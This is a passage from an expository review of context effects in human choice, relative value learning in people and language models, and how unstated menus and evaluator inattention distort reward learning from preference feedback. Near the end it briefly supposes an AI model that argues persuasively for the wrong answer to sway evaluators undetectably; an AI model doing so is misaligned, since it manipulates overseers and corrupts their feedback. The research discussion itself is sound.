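The beer that produces the attraction effect is a decoy that costs the same as X but is worse, so nobody who notices X should buy it. It is still cheaper than Y, so it isn't worse than Y in every way. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave 153 business students choices like this between cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets. In one case, the share who chose a particular car over its rival was 44% without a decoy and 66% with one.

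The attraction effect violates regularity, the condition that adding an option never increases the share of an existing one, so no mixture of fixed tastes can explain it. The effect was much smaller when 93 of the students repeated the task two weeks later without the decoys. Among them, the decoy raised the target's share only from 53% to 56%, perhaps because many repeated their earlier answers.

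Huber and colleagues suggest several causes. The decoy widens the range of quality on the menu from 20 points to 30, which may make Y's 20-point lead over X look smaller. People may also compare the options in pairs and favor X because it clearly beats the decoy, while Y has no clear win over either alternative. Each person would then be judging the options by their average win rate.

In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when it is in the middle. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Tversky and Simonson with cameras that were low, medium or high in both price and quality. When people could choose only the low or the medium camera, about half chose each. When the high camera was added, about a quarter chose the low one, half the medium and a quarter the high.

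These shares don't violate regularity, because no camera's share rose. But fixed rankings could produce them only if all the buyers of the expensive camera came from the people who had picked the cheapest one. Half of that group would have to like the expensive camera best, the cheap one next and the medium one least, an odd order. A simpler explanation is that some people prefer the middle option, whatever the menu. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Ugander (2017), in *Comparison-Based Choices*, give an example in which shoppers choose $15 from a menu of $10, $15 and $20, but $20 from a menu of $15, $20 and $25. They prove that if a person always follows a rule like "take the middle one", an algorithm can learn the rule about as efficiently as it can sort a list.

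The similarity effect works in the opposite direction from attraction. In the version *Learning What to Want* describes, people slightly prefer X to Y, but choose Y more often than X once a third option much like X is added. For instance, X's 55% share might split into 28% for X and 27% for its near-copy, while Y keeps its 45%. This can happen when people with fixed tastes split their votes, or when one person's mood varies from day to day. The similarity effect alone therefore doesn't show that the menu changed anyone's preferences.

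All three effects conflict with models that give each option one fixed number and make the chance of choosing it rise with that number. Luce's formula is the standard example. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* explains that in such a model, adding an option can never reverse which of two others is more likely to be chosen.

### Disputes over the attraction effect

The attraction effect appeared in dozens of experiments after 1982, but most of them described every option with numbers. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 studies, with 68 to 681 participants each, in which people could see, taste or recognise at least one feature of the options. None found an attraction effect. Adding diluted grape Kool-Aid to a choice between cherry and grape reduced the share who chose normal grape from 53% to 39%, though this could have been chance. The clearest change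 was also opposite to the attraction effect, with the share who chose Volvic water falling from 70% to 52% when the menu included a bottle called Duck Fart Spring Water.

The researchers then tested whether the numbers had caused this result. People chose between a safe gamble, such as a 73% chance of $197, and a risky one, such as a 28% chance of $516. The decoy was a slightly worse version of the risky gamble. Some people read the probability as a number, and others saw it as the shaded part of a wheel.

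| Experiment | Probability shown as | Chose the risky gamble, no decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 507 people, prizes of about $200 and $500 | Number | 14% | 28% |
| | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| 791 people, prizes of about $12 and $30 | Number | 21% | 37% |
| | Wheel | 34% | 35% |

The decoy doubled or nearly doubled the share of people choosing the risky gamble when the probabilities were given as numbers, but it had almost no effect when they were shown on wheels. In another study, of 511 people, half estimated the wheels' probabilities as numbers before choosing, and the effect still didn't appear. Frederick and colleagues also tried and failed to replicate five earlier studies that had reported the effect with more realistic options.

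*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) reports 91 attempts to produce the effect across 23 kinds of product, of which only 11 gave reliable results. Simonson argued in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, a reply to Frederick's group, that these failures are unsurprising, because a decoy has little influence if people care much more about something else, such as a favourite flavour, or don't notice that the decoy is worse. Simonson maintains that the effect is common when price is one of the features.

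Both sides could be right about the cases they have in mind. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* lists reports of the attraction effect outside shopping, in simple visual judgments, movement planning, animals and slime mould. But some of the evidence may need re-analysis. Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022) identify pitfalls in a widely used measure of context effects and propose other tests in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*.

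### The last apple

Choices that depend on the menu can be reasonable. The economist Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest who is offered the last apple in a bowl and politely takes nothing. With two apples in the bowl, the same guest would have taken one. Adding a second apple raises the chance of taking the first, so the guest violates regularity just as a shopper influenced by a decoy does.

Huber and colleagues mention two similar cases from earlier work. A woman in a small town may refuse to buy a hat if the shop has another just like it, because a neighbour could wear the same one. A diner who never orders the most expensive dish may order the steak once the menu also includes lobster. In each case, the person has a stable rule about how an option should relate to the others.

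One response is to describe the options more fully. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different acts, and a guest can consistently rank the first below taking nothing and the second above it. But if we can always redescribe options like this, no pattern of choices counts as inconsistent. A shopper could say that a beer next to a worse one is a different product. Someone has to decide which features of a menu are good reasons for choosing differently, and they can't decide this from the choices alone. An engineer might want a system to learn the guest's manners but ignore the shopper's response to the decoy.

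### Learning what a symbol is worth

Psychologists study the lasting influence of menus with a two-part task. In the learning phase, people see abstract symbols in fixed groups, usually pairs, and choose one each time. Each symbol pays out with a probability they have to discover. In the transfer phase, the researchers put symbols from different groups together and ask which is better, without showing any more payoffs. People who have learned what each symbol pays can answer correctly, but those who have only learned which symbol was better in each group will make mistakes.

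In *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* (Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues, 2015), people chose between two symbols in pairs that could either win or lose money. In a winning pair, one symbol won 50 cents 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time. In a losing pair, the symbols lost 50 cents at the same two rates. For some pairs, people saw only the result of the symbol they chose, and for others they saw the results of both.

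People learned equally well to win and to avoid losing. This is puzzling if they learn from the actual amounts, because someone who avoids a loss gets nothing, and nothing gives no reason to repeat the choice. The researchers' explanation is that people measure each result against the average for the pair. After each result, they update the symbol's value by

new value = old value + α × (result − pair average − old value)

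where α is the learning rate. The average of the losing pair is −25 cents. If α is 0.3 and the symbol's value starts at zero, avoiding a loss raises its value by 0.3 × (0 + 25) = 7.5 cents. Without the pair average in the formula, the value would stay at zero.

This centring helps people learn, but it distorts their values when they later compare symbols from different pairs. After enough practice, each symbol's value approaches its average payoff minus the pair's average:

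| Symbol | Average payoff | Value after centring |
|---|---|---|
| Wins 75% of the time | +37.5¢ | +12.5¢ |
| Wins 25% of the time | +12.5¢ | −12.5¢ |
| Loses 25% of the time | −12.5¢ | +12.5¢ |
| Loses 75% of the time | −37.5¢ | −12.5¢ |

In the transfer phase, people chose the symbol that lost 25% of the time more often than the one that won 25% of the time, although the losing symbol was worth 25 cents less. This happened only when they had seen the results of both symbols in a pair during learning, which made the pair's average easier to work out. But Palminteri and colleagues also found that people preferred the best winning symbol to the best losing one. If people had fully centred values on each pair's average, they would have valued the two equally, so they kept some information about the actual amounts.

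### Scaling by range

Later experiments found that people also adjust for the size of the stakes. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues, 2018), 60 people learned about pairs of symbols that could win or lose either €1 or 10 cents. In the transfer phase, they chose the better symbol from the 10-cent winning pair 71% of the times it appeared. They chose the worse symbol from the €1 winning pair only 41% of the time, although it paid 25 cents on average and the better 10-cent symbol paid 7.5 cents.

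Centring alone predicts this mistake, since 7.5 − 5 = 2.5 and 25 − 50 = −25. The better evidence for scaling comes from the learning phase. Centring leaves a gap of 50 cents between the two symbols in a €1 pair and only 5 cents in a 10-cent pair, so people should have found the small stakes much harder to learn from. In fact they did only moderately worse. The model that fitted best mixed the two kinds of information:

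recorded result = ω × relative result + (1 − ω) × actual result

A person records only whether the result was good for that pair if ω is 1, and only the amount if ω is 0. Bavard and colleagues found that people's ω was between 0 and 1.

The same group later tested 800 people with pairs of symbols that paid 10 points or nothing, and pairs that paid 1 point or nothing. In the crucial transfer question, people chose between a symbol with a 25% chance of 10 points and one with a 75% chance of 1 point. They chose the first only 42% of the time, although its average payoff is 2.5 points and the other's is 0.75. If a win counts as 1 in either kind of pair, the remembered values are 0.25 and 0.75, which puts the symbols in the wrong order.

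Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2023), in *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*, repeated the experiment with 561 people in 11 countries: Argentina, Chile, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, Morocco, Russia and the United States. They always showed people both results. In the crucial question, people chose the better symbol 33% of the time on average, and less than half the time in every country.

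A dislike of risk could also make someone choose the symbol with the 75% chance. To check this, Anlló and colleagues told people the probabilities and prizes of the same options. People then chose the better option about 60% of the time, so risk aversion can't explain the mistake. Attitudes to the described gambles varied between countries, but the researchers found no significant differences between countries in how people made the mistake with learned symbols. With about 51 people per country, the study could have missed small differences.

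### Range or total

There is more than one way to adjust a payoff to its group. Neuroscientists have usually favoured dividing it by the total of all the payoffs on offer, as in models of how the brain processes brightness. Another possibility is to record its position between the lowest and highest payoffs:

range value = (payoff − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Pairs can't easily distinguish the two rules, so Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, also used groups of three. They ran eight experiments with 500 people in total. In the basic design, the groups had average payoffs of 14 and 50; 14, 32 and 50; 14 and 86; and 14, 50 and 86. The rules give these values to some of the symbols:

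| Symbol's payoff | Others in its group | Position in the range | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 14, 32 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 14, 86 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 86 | 14 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 86 | 14, 50 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

In the first experiment and two variants of it, with 50 people each, the best symbol in a group of three seemed slightly better, if anything, than an equally good one in a pair. It would have seemed much worse if people had divided by the total. People also undervalued a symbol worth 50 if it came from a group with one worth 86, as the range rule predicts. Three more experiments with slightly different groups, again with 50 people each, led to the same conclusion.

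The range rule didn't fit people's choices perfectly. When symbols worth 86 and symbols worth 50 had both been the best in their groups, people still chose the ones worth 86 more often, so they hadn't forgotten the amounts completely. They also treated the middle symbol of three as barely better than the worst. To account for the low value of the middle symbol, Bavard and Palminteri raised the range value to a power, which averaged about 3. The middle symbol's value is then 0.5³, or about 0.13, instead of 0.5.

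The last two experiments, with 100 people each, explored why. For some groups, the best symbol was visible but unavailable on half or three-quarters of the trials, so people often had to take the middle one. They later valued the middle symbol considerably more. The researchers suggest that people give more attention to the results of their own choices, and so undervalue an option they almost never pick.

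Participants also rated each symbol's average payoff on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings had the same distortions as the choices and almost perfectly predicted how often people picked each symbol. So asking for an absolute number doesn't remove the influence of the original group of symbols if people never learned the payoffs properly.

### A bonus for picking the best

Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, propose a simpler explanation. They imagine someone who orders chocolate ice cream and then discovers that the cart also has pistachio, which they like more. The chocolate is as good as before, but the person wanted the best flavour and has failed to get it. Their model adds a bonus for success:

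recorded result = ω × bonus + (1 − ω) × actual result

The bonus is 1 for picking the best available option and 0 otherwise. Suppose we scale payoffs so that 14 becomes 0, 50 becomes 0.5 and 86 becomes 1. With ω at 0.5, a payoff of 50 is recorded as 0.75 when it is the best available and 0.25 when it isn't.

This explains the low value of middle symbols without an extra power, because they usually earn no bonus. It also makes nearly the same predictions as range scaling in most experiments, and for the 2018 data its formula is mathematically equivalent to the mixture that fitted best. Molinaro and Collins estimated what share of participants each model described best in three existing datasets:

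| Participants | Bonus | Range scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 34% | 19% |
| 60 | 45% | 52% |
| 75, including 47 with schizophrenia or a related disorder | 50% | 39% |

These results don't clearly favour either explanation, so another experiment was designed to separate them. Fifty people learned about two groups of three symbols, worth 14, 50 and 86 in each group. Sometimes all three symbols in a group were available, and sometimes only two. When there were two, the middle symbol was often paired with the worst one in the first group and with the best one in the second. Its position in the overall range was the same in both groups, but it earned the bonus more often in the first group.

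In the transfer phase, people chose the middle symbol from the first group over the symbol of equal value from the second 76% of the time. They also rated it higher, at 56 on average compared with 39. The result held in a second sample of 55 people.

Range scaling could still explain this preference if people treated each pair as a separate menu, because the middle symbol is the better option in one pair and the worse option in the other. Molinaro and Collins therefore ran a version in which the unavailable symbol and its payoff stayed on the screen, and found the same preference. This makes it less likely that people treated the pairs as separate menus, although they may still compare only the symbols they can choose.

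### The same bias in language models

In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) gave language models a version of the task. Eight slot machines came in four pairs, with average payoffs of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. Each prompt listed every payoff so far, so the task didn't require memory.

GPT-4 Turbo learned the pairs almost perfectly. But when the researchers regrouped the machines, it tended to prefer a machine that had been the better one in its pair to a machine that had been the worse one but paid $3 more. It usually chose correctly when the difference was larger. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 showed only weak signs of this bias.

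Changes to the prompt had large effects. When each line of the history showed the difference in dollars between the two machines' payoffs, both models became strongly biased. Llama 2 then chose a $33 machine over an $18 one in only 6 of 30 runs. Listing every payoff on its own line, without showing which machines had appeared together, nearly removed GPT-4 Turbo's bias but had little effect on Llama 2's.

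Asking both models to estimate each machine's payoff in dollars before choosing eliminated the bias. Asking them to rate their feelings about each machine from 1 to 7 did not help, and the ratings followed the relative pattern. A similar question about expected payoffs had also reduced the bias in people. Concrete units may help because a dollar means the same thing in every pair, while a 6 out of 7 can mean "good for this pair".

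The researchers followed this with 1,200 runs of five tasks on four models in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024). They again compared a neutral list of payoffs with one that spelled out the differences:

| | Neutral list | Differences spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices in the original groups | 74.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct choices after regrouping | 77.1% | 73.4% |
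| Chose the option that had done better in its group | 69.8% | 82.9% |

Spelling out the comparisons in the prompt generally helped the models choose within the original groups but made them slightly worse at choosing between groups. Hayes and colleagues found the bias in four of the five tasks when the prompt included the comparisons, and in two when it used the neutral list. Llama 2, however, did slightly better after regrouping when given the comparisons, and GPT-4 gained nothing from them during learning because it was already close to perfect.

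These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers told them to answer without explaining their reasoning. Simply asking them to estimate the payoffs removed the bias, so newer models that reason before answering may not show it on such an easy task. The experiments also tested what models infer from a prompt, not what they learn when training changes their weights.

### People who judge AI outputs

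The experiments on attraction and compromise used products and gambles, and those on relative learning used symbols that earned participants money or points. No participants judged the output of an AI system, so we can only guess whether the results apply to people who evaluate chatbots.

The studies by Bansal and colleagues and by Song and colleagues show that seeing a second output affects how people judge the first. But they varied whether people saw a second output at all. They did not test whether adding a decoy or a more extreme option would reverse a preference between two others.

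The attraction effect may be weak for ordinary chatbot answers, because people read the answers instead of comparing them in a table of numbers. It could be stronger on a screen that shows each answer's scores for accuracy and style. The compromise effect might lead people to favor a medium-length answer when the menu also includes a very short one and a very long one. Engineers could easily test both predictions by showing the same two answers with different third options.

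Relative learning could matter even if evaluators only see pairs. Someone who has spent a morning reading poor answers may start to see a mediocre one as good. If evaluators' standards rise with experience, that would also fit the growing share of "both are bad" votes on chatbot answers, although that growth has other causes too.

### Scores that depend on the menu

A choice model can represent context effects by letting an option's score change with the menu. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, developed the context-dependent model, in which every option raises or lowers the score of every other. If u_xz is the effect of option z on option x, the score of x on menu C is

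s(x, C) = Σ u_xz

where the sum runs over the other options on the menu. Luce's formula then turns these scores into chances of being chosen.

Suppose the beers X and Y don't affect each other's scores, so each gets half the choices when they are the only options. The decoy D raises X's score by 1 and doesn't affect Y's. X lowers D's score by 4, and Y doesn't affect it. With all three on the menu, the scores are 1 for X, 0 for Y and −4 for D. X's share rises to 73%, Y's falls to 27%, and D gets about 0.5%. In a model with fixed scores, adding an option could never increase X's share.

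Comparisons of two options at a time can't reveal these effects. When only X and D are on offer, the gap between their scores is 1 − (−4) = 5, so X wins 99.3% of the time. The gap would also be 5 if D had no effect on X and X lowered D's score by 5. People would then choose between any two of the beers at the same rates, but on the menu of three, X and Y would each get 49.8% of the choices. Seshadri and colleagues prove that data from menus of any single size can't determine the effects. Data from every menu of two different sizes can, unless the two sizes are pairs and the complete list.

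The model includes only the effect of one option on another, but the compromise effect may depend on a combination, since an option is in the middle only if there are others on both sides of it. In *DeepHalo*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a neural network that can include such combinations. It calculates scores from the options' features, such as price and travel time, so it can also score new options. In its basic form, one layer captures the effects of single options, a second layer adds the effects of pairs, and so on. Engineers can limit the size of the combinations by limiting the number of layers.

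Zhang and colleagues used invented market shares for soft drinks to check that the network finds the right effects. Half the customers want a cola and half want lemonade. Coke gets 50% of the choices against 7-Up, but only 1% when Pepsi is also available, because nearly every cola drinker prefers Pepsi. The network correctly learned that Pepsi lowers Coke's score relative to 7-Up's.

They also tested it on real records of hotel bookings and of trips in the San Francisco area. The table converts their results into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the option people actually chose:

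| Data | Fixed scores (Luce) | Effects of single options | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel bookings | 46.1% | 46.9% | 47.3% |
| Trips to work | 38.7% | 44.2% | 44.6% |
| Shopping trips | 17.8% | 20.8% | 21.7% |

Most of the improvement on the travel data came from the effects of single options. On the shopping data, a version of DeepHalo limited to combinations of two other options fit almost exactly as well as the full model.

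The improvement doesn't prove that the menu changed individual travellers' preferences. The data combine many people's choices, so vote splitting could also explain it, as it does in the soft-drink example.

A menu-dependent model would also be harder to use as a reward model. Training a language model normally requires one score per response, but here the score depends on which other responses are on the menu. Engineers would have to choose a standard menu to calculate scores, and a different standard menu could reverse the ranking of two responses.

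## What the evaluator could choose and what the evaluator noticed

To learn from a choice, an engineer has to know what the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts, but the shopper doesn't notice it because its packaging is dull. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

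Suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that the shopper values the flashy packet 2 points more than the plain one or 2 points less. According to the Bradley–Terry formula, a shopper who saw both would buy the flashy packet 88% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. One purchase therefore raises the robot's confidence that the shopper prefers the flashy packet from 50% to 88%, and three purchases raise it to 99.8%. But a shopper who noticed only the flashy packet would have bought it in either case, so the robot should have stayed at 50%.

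Evaluators who compare two chatbot answers at least have both on the screen, but they can still miss the difference that matters, such as a wrong dose in a well-written answer.

### Feedback as a choice from an unstated menu

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when the options aren't listed. Interpreting the feedback requires knowing what else the person could have done and what each option would have meant for the robot's behaviour. The robot can then use Luce's formula, with the rewards multiplied by a number for how reliably the person picks the best option.

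The off switch is a good example. Pressing a button has no value in itself, but the person could have done nothing and let the robot carry on. Pressing the button therefore means that stopping here is better than whatever the robot was about to do. Other kinds of feedback work similarly:

| What the person does | What they could have done | What the robot can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two clips | Picked the other | The chosen clip is better |
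| Demonstrates a task | Demonstrated it any other way | This way is better than the others |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Pushed it somewhere else | The corrected movement is better than other corrections |
| Presses the off switch | Nothing | Stopping is better than continuing |
| Praises the robot | Punished it | The robot did better than the person expected |

The last row draws on studies that found people reward and punish a robot relative to their expectations. Praise, though it looks like absolute feedback, compares the robot's behaviour with an alternative the person only imagines.

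A robot can also interpret an instruction by considering what else the person could have said, even when no one has listed the alternatives. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by never moving, but it can rule out that reading because someone who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. Even the type of feedback is a choice, since a person who presses the off switch could have corrected the robot or spoken to it instead.

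A single act can be very informative if the evaluator chose it from many options. A demonstration is a choice among all possible paths, while a comparison rules out only one alternative. In tests by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most useful feedback when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. However, when the options are unstated, the engineer has to guess what they were and may guess wrong.

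### When the learner assumes the wrong menu

Some wrong guesses about the menu are easy to detect. If a person does something that isn't on the assumed menu, the robot can detect the error and fall back on safe behaviour. Freedman and colleagues studied the harder cases, in which the person's choice is on both the real menu and the assumed one.

They used four small grid worlds with patches of lava and a goal in one corner. A simulated person demonstrated the best path on their own menu. The robot used this to estimate how much the person cared about lava and about time, and then planned its own path. The researchers compared the true reward of that path with what the robot would have earned if it had known the real menu. They sorted the errors into five classes, with 24 trials of each:

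| Class | Error in the assumed menu | Was the best option really available to the person? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Includes extra options | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Includes extra options | No | 0.23 |
| B3 | Both | No | 2.06 |

A negative loss means that the robot did slightly better with the wrong menu. The median loss was zero in every class, so the error often made no difference to the robot's path. The high average for B3 comes from a few very large losses, the largest of which was 24.7.

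The losses for A1 and A2 are exact opposites, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. When the best option is on both menus, the person picks it from either one. Swapping the real and assumed menus therefore leaves the feedback unchanged and turns a loss into an equal gain. If the original and swapped versions are equally likely, the average loss is zero, though any one robot can still do badly.

B3 errors can make the robot learn the opposite of what the person wants. In one example, the person can demonstrate only two bad paths and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumes the person could have chosen this path or several shorter ones with less lava, but leaves out the even worse path that the person rejected. The chosen path is the worst of these assumed options, so the robot concludes that the person prefers longer paths with more lava.

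With a B2 error, the assumed menu still includes everything the person turned down, so the choice normally gives the robot some evidence in the right direction. The peanut shopper's case is a B2 error that gives no such evidence, because the shopper noticed only one packet and so turned nothing down.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large menu when in doubt, because this makes B3 errors less likely. That seems reasonable for their random menus, but assuming a large menu also misleads the robot about the peanuts. In another of their experiments, the simulated person only considered paths that ended at the goal. The robot lost 0.67 because it assumed that the person had also considered a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. They also suggest checking the menu with the person, which would help in both cases.

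### Close options and hidden differences

When evaluators split evenly between two responses, the Bradley–Terry model concludes that the responses are about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that one response could also be much better in a way that few evaluators notice. The paper's model is

log-odds = attention × value gap + default

The value gap is the difference that evaluators would see if they took everything relevant into account. Attention is a number, zero or higher, that measures how much this gap affects their choices. The default covers everything else that pushes them towards one response, such as its position on the screen or a familiar format. The model is based on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people look less closely when information takes more time and effort to get. Xing uses it as a simplified description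 of evaluators rather than a strict consequence of that theory.

Some invented numbers show how different situations can look alike:

| Situation | Value gap | Attention | Default | Log-odds | Better response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close in quality | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 55% |
| Large but hidden difference | 4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.2 | 55% |
| Hidden difference, and the worse response looks better | 4 | 0.05 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 43% |

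A reward model would learn a gap of 0.2 from each of the first two cases. This is a serious safety problem because a subtly misleading answer is more likely to be in the second or third row than the first.

Making up for low attention takes many more judgments. If attention in the second row were 1, a single judgment would identify the better response 98% of the time. With attention at 0.05, Xing's lower bound implies that an engineer needs at least 82 judgments to be right 95% of the time, even if there is no default.

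If the default is unknown, no number of votes is enough to determine the values. In the third row, a 43% win rate would also fit a response that really is slightly worse and that the evaluator judged with full attention and no default. More generally, Xing proves that any set of values can fit any set of win rates if the defaults make up the difference. A larger reward model can't solve this, because the missing information isn't in the votes.

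### How correct majorities can produce the wrong ranking

Unequal attention can put options in the wrong order even when the majority is right about every pair and there are no defaults. In Xing's example, A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. They could be three solutions to a maths problem. A uses an unfamiliar method, so evaluators find it hard to judge against either of the others. B and C use the same standard method, and C contains an obvious slip. For a small number ε, the log-odds are:

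| Pair | Value gap | Attention | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | ε | ε |
| A against C | 2 | ε/2 | ε |
| B against C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε |

These log-odds fail the cycle condition, so no scores can reproduce them all. To find the closest fit when evaluators compare all pairs equally often, we can use the rule that each option's predicted wins must equal its actual wins. For small log-odds, the chance of winning is about ½ plus a quarter of the log-odds, so the rule becomes a condition on sums of score gaps. With C's score set to zero, A and B give

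(r_A − r_B) + r_A = ε + ε

(r_B − r_A) + r_B = −ε + 5ε

The solution is r_A = 8ε/3 and r_B = 10ε/3, so B gets the highest score although A beats both of the others.

The same thing happens with larger gaps. If ε is 0.4, A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins only 40% against A but 88% against C, for an average of 64%. The fitted scores are about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B. B ranks first because its advantage over C is easy to see.

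The order is wrong in this example only because attention varies between pairs. If attention were the same for every pair, all the gaps would shrink by the same factor and the order would be right. A consistent default is harder to detect. If evaluators always favour concise answers by the same amount, Bradley–Terry scores can fit their choices perfectly, but the scores then measure conciseness as well as quality.

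### Testing the model on votes and response times

If attention varies between pairs, real votes should contain cycles that no set of scores can explain. Xing looked for these cycles in votes from the Chatbot Arena website. Xing removed ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs from 32 models.

Any set of log-odds can be split into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic remainder. The remainder was 4.2% of the total squared size. Some of this is noise, so Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores and simulated the votes from them 2,000 times. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and rarely reached 4.2% (p = 0.008).

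The result is good evidence that no single score per model fits these votes, but the misfit is small. The evidence weakens when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06), and the result is no longer significant if pairs with fewer votes are also included. Xing notes that the votes combine many people and prompts, which can create cycles without any lapse of attention. For instance, one model may be better at code and another at fiction. The website also chose which pairs to show. The result is therefore consistent with the attention model but does not show that inattention caused the misfit.

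Xing's other test used an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars. They had to pick the bar closer to a target angle, so the true difference between the options was known. People varied greatly in how well they could see that difference. A one-step difference raised the log-odds of a correct choice by 0.45 for one person and 2.70 for another, or success rates of about 61% and 94%.

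Response times revealed more than choices did about the size of the gap between the bars. A single choice gave 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap, while the response time gave 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. They also tended to choose the bar they had looked at longer. An extra second of looking at a bar went with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, although people may look longer at a bar because they are already leaning towards it.

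Xing cautions that this was a test of perception rather than preference, and that response time itself depends on how difficult the choice is. Response time also may not reveal differences that the evaluator hasn't noticed. Everything relevant about the bars was visible, so a slow answer usually meant a small gap, but an evaluator who doesn't know that an answer contains a false claim may choose quickly and confidently. Response times also worked poorly on the chatbot preferences that ResponseRank used.

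### Comparing research proposals

Some comparisons are hard even for experts who are trying to be careful. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten AI safety researchers to judge 135 research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure the quality of a judgment, the authors checked how often it matched those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not been part of the discussion:

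| Stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, agreement was close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, but it made strong confidence a better sign that other experts would agree. The strong-confidence figure after discussion comes from only 65 comparisons, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

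Baig and colleagues also analysed transcripts of the discussions to find out why people had disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. More time or help could fix many of these failures to notice or understand something. But researchers who read both proposals perfectly could still disagree about what would work, which accounted for 23% of disagreements, or about how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count, which accounted for 21%.

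The final test used 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Other experts would agree with an estimated 77% of these choices. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with 60%, and the others were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points.

More computation helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest, but most other models didn't clearly benefit. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. On 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question, removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points.

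The experts may not have had enough time either. They had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, which is ten minutes per proposal in total. A commenter on an online post about *TASTE* objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. Agreement between the experts doesn't show that they were right, and nobody carried out the proposed research to check their judgments.

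When researchers can run the experiments, they can judge a decision by its results instead. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight fixed research problems and measured how efficiently they used computing power to make progress, so its result doesn't depend on what an evaluator happened to notice. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. This doesn't conflict with the first study, because designing experiments for a given problem is a different skill from choosing between proposals, and Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in that study.

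### What time, help and better records can repair

More time helps if evaluators use it to find differences they would otherwise miss. In Xing's model, the information in a judgment grows with the square of attention when the log-odds are small. If careful reading takes three times as long and doubles attention, each careful judgment gives as much information as four quick ones, in the time it takes to make three. Extra time is wasted when the two answers really are equally good.

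An engineer could investigate an even split by giving some evaluators more time, or a list of the factual claims on which the two answers disagree. If their choices shift clearly towards one answer, the evaluators who split evenly probably missed something. If the split stays even, the answers may be equally good, or the difference may still be hidden. Xing recommends being especially suspicious of even splits on safety questions, where hidden differences are most likely.

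Researchers have proposed having AI systems criticise work that people can't judge well alone, or debate its merits in front of the evaluator. Xing argues that such help is valuable only if it directs the evaluator's attention to the differences that matter. An assistant that argues persuasively for the wrong answer would add a new default, and no one could tell this from the votes alone.

Records of how people made their choices can help with both unstated menus and missed differences. An annotation tool could log whether an evaluator scrolled to the end of both answers, opened a source or ran the code. Such records can show that someone never looked at something, though they can't prove that someone understood what they saw. In the peanut example, a robot with a record of where the shopper looked would know to leave the cheaper packet off the menu.

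## Training a policy on relative feedback

An agent can improve without numerical scores by trying two actions, finding out which one an evaluator prefers, and making actions like the preferred one more likely. It still has to decide which actions to try, and what to aim for when no action beats all the others.

### Duelling bandits

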